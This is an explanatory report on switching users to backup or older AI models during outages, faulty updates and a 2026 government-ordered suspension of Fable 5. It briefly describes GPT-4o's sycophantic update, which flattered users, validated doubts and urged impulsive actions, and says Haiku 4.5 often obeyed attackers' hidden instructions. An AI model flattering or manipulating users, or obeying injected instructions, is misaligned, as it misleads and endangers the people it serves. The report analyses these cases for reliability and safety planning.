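Code completion, which suggests code as a programmer types, has less spare capacity. GitLab normally sends 75 percent of these requests to a model called Codestral at one provider and 25 percent to the same model on Google's Vertex. If the first provider fails, engineers can send everything to Vertex. But Vertex accepts at most 2.2 million tokens (pieces of text) per minute in each region, and peak demand in Europe is about 5.4 million. Vertex can therefore handle only about 40 percent of that peak, and GitLab warns in its instructions that sending it everything at that time will cause errors. If the software retried each failed request up to twice, about 84 percent of attempts would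 fail.

If both providers fail, GitLab's engineers can switch to Claude Sonnet 4.5, though GitLab notes that its quality and speed differ from Codestral's. For this feature, they change the traffic shares in the code and redeploy through an expedited process.

### Remedies and their limits

Gabrielson mainly recommends using the backup all the time, so that faults appear on ordinary days. GitLab does this by sending 25 percent of its traffic to Vertex. This confirms that the connection works and that the answers are acceptable, but it doesn't show what happens at 100 percent. To test that, Google suggests regularly running a few servers close to overload. If the fallback model is weaker, constant use also means that some users always get worse answers.

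Reserved capacity is the most direct protection. Google gives the example of a service that peaks at 19,000 requests per second and runs on groups of servers that can each handle 5,000. Four groups could handle the peak, but the service needs about six to survive losing any two. For language models, the spare machines are expensive accelerators, and *IC-Cache* (2025) notes that companies often need a lot of spare capacity just to stay fast during ordinary surges. In the worked example, the fallback model would need capacity for more than 4,200 requests per second, three times its load, to be certain of recovering by itself with two retries per request.

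Limiting retries is much cheaper. Under a retry budget, a service accepts retries only up to a fixed share of first attempts, such as 10 percent. In the worked example, that would cap traffic at 1,540 attempts per second. If each failed attempt uses a tenth of the capacity that an answer does, the model would answer about 940 requests per second instead of 740. When errors indicate that a model is overloaded, AWS's *Scaling and throughput best practices* tells developers to wait longer after each failure, vary the delay at random so that programs don't all retry at once, and send fewer simultaneous requests if the errors continue.

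In Zhang and Wang's tests, a system with a retry budget recovered but answered only about half of the requests that arrived during the surge, no more than it did with no intervention. When each retry was attached to the work already under way for the same request, the system answered all of them, though up to half of the answers came late. This works only if the retry goes to the same model. Software that responds to a timeout by trying a different model starts the work over, and may leave the first model still working on an answer that won't be used.

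Whether shedding load helps depends on which load a service sheds. Huang and Liu compared seven matched cases in which a server was already stuck. Limiting new sessions rescued one, while pausing some of the sessions already in progress, so that the rest fitted in the cache, rescued all seven within about six minutes. A service that only turns away new sessions may therefore stay stuck. Pausing sessions doesn't add capacity, however, and in tests with a larger model the queue kept growing slowly even after the cache had recovered.

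*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory, simulation and small-scale emulation to predict when a service becomes vulnerable. A company could use these methods to work out in advance how much traffic its fallback model can take before a brief surge would leave it overloaded even after the surge ends.

Moving traffic gradually prevents many of these problems. Google recommends starting with a low rate of requests and raising it once the cache has filled. Huang and Liu recommend the same after restarts and model updates. A company that plans a rollback can move 5 percent of users, check error rates and refusals, and then move more. When the primary model has failed or a government has ordered its withdrawal, the company can move traffic gradually only by refusing most users at first. It therefore needs to decide in advance whom to serve first,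 and O'Brien and colleagues would give priority to safety-critical customers.

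## Incidents in which users were moved to another model at once

OpenAI and Anthropic have moved many users to another model at short notice, sometimes by accident. The clearest success was OpenAI's rollback in April 2025, when the fault was a few days old and the earlier version didn't have it. In the other cases, the replacement was weaker or shared the problem, or the fault was outside the model.

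| When | What triggered the move | What took over | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI found an update to GPT-4o too flattering | The previous version of GPT-4o | About 24 hours |
| August 2025 | GPT-5's router broke | Weaker versions of GPT-5 | At once |
| August 2025 | OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT | GPT-5 | As GPT-5 rolled out |
| August to September 2025 | A bug at Anthropic misrouted requests | The same model on unsuitable servers | Gradually, over four weeks |
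| June 2026 | The US government put export controls on Fable 5 | Opus 4.8, for most users | About three and a half hours |

### Fable 5 disappears for 18 days

Anthropic received the US government's order on Fable 5 at 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and gave no details of the security concern. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known use of US export controls of this kind. Anthropic posted its suspension notice about three and a half hours after the order arrived, according to IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026).

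Opus 4.8 was the nearest substitute, and AWS told customers they could keep using it, according to a notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). The change was probably mild for most people, because they had been using Opus 4.8 or something weaker the week before, and few businesses could have rebuilt their software around Fable 5 in three days. Programs that specified Fable 5 would still have needed a new setting or a fallback rule.

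The vetted organisations that used Mythos 5 to defend computer systems lost more, because no other Claude model was as good at that work. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. Everyone else got Fable 5 back on July 1, the day after the government lifted the controls.

The order did little to counter the technique that prompted it, because Opus 4.8 could do the same work. But the suspension gave Anthropic time to train the classifier that now blocks the technique on Fable 5. Anthropic objected that if governments recalled models over a single narrow jailbreak, leading developers could hardly release anything new. But nobody knows at first how broadly a new jailbreak works, and withdrawing the model limits the damage while testers find out. That argument is weaker here because the remaining models weren't much less capable at the task.

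### Did Opus 4.8 struggle under the extra load?

Opus 4.8 had repeated errors while Fable 5 was unavailable. The first incident began 73 minutes after the suspension notice and lasted eight minutes, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). For 37 minutes on June 16, about 10 percent of requests to all Sonnet and Opus models failed, and Opus 4.8's failure rate stayed at that level for another 80 minutes, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026). Service was degraded, but most requests still succeeded. If failures were independent, a program that retried twice would have gone unanswered on only about one request in a thousand.

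Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) is one of six status entries with that title from June 17 to 23. The table counts incidents whose titles name Opus 4.8, using Anthropic's status page and three services that track it. The counts are minimums and exclude incidents that affected Claude models in general.

| Period | Days | Incidents | Incidents per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the suspension (May 29 to June 12) | 15 | 4 | 1.9 |
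| During the suspension (June 13 to 30) | 18 | 11 | 4.3 |
| After Fable 5 returned (July) | 31 | 4 | 0.9 |

The weekly rate of incidents more than doubled during the suspension and fell sharply afterwards, as you would expect if displaced users had overloaded Opus 4.8. But there were only 15 incidents in the 33 days before and during the suspension. If they had fallen at random over those days, at least 11 would have landed in the suspension about 11 percent of the time.

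The incidents also came in clusters. Six of the 11 fell within 21 hours on June 16 and 17, and could have been one recurring fault. If incidents less than 12 hours apart count as one episode, there were three episodes before the suspension, six during it and four after. A split as uneven as three and six would occur by chance about 35 percent of the time.

Opus 4.8 had also shown signs of strain on June 6, three days before Fable 5 launched, when users got overload errors, according to IsDown's *Opus 4.8 degraded service* (2026). Anthropic's status page for June 10 listed the Claude API's uptime over the previous 90 days as 99.17 percent, equivalent to about 18 hours of downtime. The uptime calculation also counts partial outages (Anthropic, 2026).

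The timing of the first incident is weak evidence that extra load caused it. IsDown's *Is Claude Down?* reports a long-run average of 28.2 Claude incidents a month. At that rate, an incident would begin within 73 minutes after a random moment about 5 percent of the time. But removing two models from a live service could have caused a brief fault even without extra load.

The overload explanation has another weakness. Opus 4.8 had served most of these users until June 9, so their return should not have raised its load far above the earlier level unless Fable 5 had attracted many new customers or Anthropic had moved machines away from Opus 4.8 for the launch. The suspension also freed the machines that had been running Fable 5. Anthropic gave no cause for the errors in its status entries, and the sequence of events doesn't establish one. Daily request counts and capacity figures for Opus 4.8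 would largely settle whether overload caused the errors.

On June 23, a larger outage affected several Claude models for about 85 minutes. Users reported failed connections and lost chat context, according to IsDown's *Elevated error rate across multiple models* (2026). ThousandEyes detected the problem independently, as described in its *Claude Outage Analysis* (2026). The Next Web's *Claude's latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) noted that Anthropic had not published a root cause. This outage is even harder to attribute to displaced users, since it also affected models other than the one that replaced Fable 5.

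Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in stages, first on its own services, with the cloud providers to follow. According to Anthropic, subscribers could use up to half of their weekly usage limit on the model for the first week, and after that they had to buy credits. Limits like these keep a returning model from receiving all its old traffic at once.

### A rollback to a safer version

OpenAI reduced risk by rolling GPT-4o back to an older version. In late April 2025, it had released an update that made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

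OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. On April 29, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the rollback was complete for free users but not yet for paying customers, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

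OpenAI therefore took longer to find the fault than to undo it. Its tests before release had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check for sycophancy and decided to trust the test and trial results.

The trial was badly suited to detecting this fault. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes this helped weaken the main reward that had kept flattery in check. A trial that measures whether people like the answers tends to favour a model that has learned to please them. A company could make the same mistake when choosing a fallback model by picking the one users rate most highly.

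The previous version was a good replacement. Users and developers were used to it because it had been in service until a few days earlier, and OpenAI knew how it behaved with hundreds of millions of people. It also had not been through the latest round of training, which caused the fault.

OpenAI described the earlier version as more balanced but gave no sycophancy scores for either one, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The case is also weak evidence for falling back to a less capable model. The update mainly changed GPT-4o's personality, and the two versions were probably about equally capable, with the earlier one safer because it lacked a particular fault.

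### GPT-5's broken router

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's older models with GPT-5, a group of models behind a router that chose which one responded. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) lists a main model, a smaller and faster one, and several reasoning models.

The router failed on the first day. In a post reproduced by Willison (2025), Altman wrote that it had been down "for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result. He did not say how many requests it misdirected or which model answered them, but his description implies that many users got a weaker model than OpenAI intended.

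VentureBeat reported that users posted examples of basic mistakes, including a wrong answer to 5.9 = x + 5.11. Readers can't tell from these examples how much damage the router did, because people outside OpenAI couldn't see which model had produced an answer, and a stronger one might have made the same mistake. OpenAI promised to show more clearly which model was active and to make it easier for users to ask for a reasoning model themselves.

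A service that routes requests between models needs a default for when the router breaks. Defaulting to the weak model gives users worse answers but probably keeps the service up, while defaulting to the strong model maintains quality only until computing capacity runs out. OpenAI's API traffic roughly doubled in the 24 hours around the launch, so sending everything to the strongest model might have caused an outage. The public record doesn't show whether the weaker models also gave more harmful answers that day.

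### The return of GPT-4o

Many users objected to losing GPT-4o even though OpenAI presented GPT-5 as an improvement. Goldman reports that some people had treated their favourite models as therapists, friends or romantic partners, while developers complained that their results had got worse. The day after the launch, Altman said that subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, a paid plan, could keep using GPT-4o, an option free users did not get. He said OpenAI would watch how much subscribers used it before deciding how long to offer it.

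This was a move to a newer model, but any mass switch can cause the same problem. People rely partly on a model's tone and habits, so a replacement with better test scores can still disrupt someone who depends on the old one. Losing a familiar model overnight could itself harm a person in distress.

The protests do not show that GPT-4o was safer. People can become attached to a model because it flatters them, and OpenAI had rolled back GPT-4o in April for flattering users. GPT-5 wasn't clearly safe for these users either, since the August version of its fast model did badly in OpenAI's later tests on emotional reliance. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back because customers wanted it, which was a reasonable commercial decision but is little evidence about risk.

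### Worse answers from the same model

On August 5, 2025, a bug at Anthropic began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, where the same model gave worse answers. Problems like this sometimes lead users to suspect that a company has secretly moved them to a cheaper model.

At first the bug misrouted about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, Anthropic changed how it spread traffic across its servers, and as a result 16 percent of requests were misrouted in the worst hour, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Two other bugs overlapped with this one. Anthropic also runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, so users saw different symptoms depending on where their requests went.

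The misrouting lasted until September 4. In *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users whose detailed reports had helped it isolate the bugs, and said it never deliberately lowers quality because of demand. A company that can take a month to notice that some requests are going to the wrong servers could also miss a fallback rule that sends some of them to the wrong model.

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained about its quality for six weeks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the complaints to three separate changes to the product, including one to reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before answering. The model's weights had not changed, so restoring an older model would not have removed the cause. Anthropic fixed the product instead.

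A billing fault can also force people onto another model. On July 17, 2026, Anthropic's software wrongly required extra credits from people who tried to select Fable 5, and the company took 71 minutes to close the incident, according to Pulsetic's *Incident #5648*. Anyone without credits had to wait or use another model. No safety concern or shortage was involved, so using the weaker model that afternoon meant more errors with no offsetting benefit.

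### Primary and fallback models that fail together

A capacity fallback works only if the fallback model is still running when the primary model fails. Models from the same company often share machines, networks and software, so one fault can stop both.

Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History* lists four incidents between mid-August and early October 2026 that named a Fable model. In two of them, on August 18 and September 22, Opus 5 failed too. If the two models failed independently and Opus 5 were down about 1 percent of the time, the chance of at least two overlaps in four incidents would be well under 1 percent, so the overlapping failures almost certainly had shared causes.

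In one September incident, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 began to fail at about the same time, but errors on Opus 5 continued for roughly half an hour after Fable 5.1 recovered. During that half hour, biology requests that a classifier diverted from Fable 5.1 would have gone from a working model to a failing one. In the other two incidents, on September 15 and October 5, only the Fable and Mythos models had errors, so an older model could have taken over.

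The longest joint failure was on August 5. Pulsetic's *Degraded performance of multiple models* (2026) records that the newest Mythos, Fable, Opus and Sonnet models all had errors in an incident that stayed open for seven hours. On September 29, the fault was in the services around the models. Many people couldn't sign in or start new chats for part of that outage, so switching models would not have helped them.

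A backup from another company avoids most of these shared faults, but switching to it changes behaviour more. If many businesses choose the same backup, it could also receive all their traffic in the same hour.

### What makes a rollback work

Before moving all users to an older model, a company needs to know whether that model has the same fault. GPT-4o's earlier version didn't have the new sycophancy problem, so the rollback removed it. But Opus 4.8 could do what the Amazon researchers had gotten Fable 5 to do, so the public still had access to that ability after the suspension. Checking for the fault can take less time than the switch. Anthropic said on the day of the order that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities.

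The risk also depends on how long the older model has been out of regular use. The previous version of GPT-4o and Opus 4.8 had both been doing the same job within the past week, so they were still compatible with most of the software around them. A model that has been out of use for a year may lack protection against newer attacks. Haiku 4.5, for example, obeyed attackers' hidden instructions far more often than Haiku 5.5, so a company that moved its agents back to Haiku 4.5 to avoid a new fault could bring back a much larger vulnerability.

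A narrower fix is often better if engineers can find the cause. OpenAI's change to the system prompt took effect before the rollback started, and Anthropic's new classifier dealt with the reported technique and allowed Fable 5 to return. But the prompt change only reduced the sycophancy, and the classifier flags more harmless programming requests. It is sensible to apply the quick fix at once and roll back only if the remaining harm is worse than the harm the older model would cause.

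Finally, the older model has to be ready to run. OpenAI kept GPT-4o working under real traffic by letting Plus subscribers keep using it, which is close to what Gabrielson recommends for backups. But a model that serves only some paying customers may not have the capacity for everyone. Keeping old models available also creates a safety risk, because attackers can choose them even when there is no incident.
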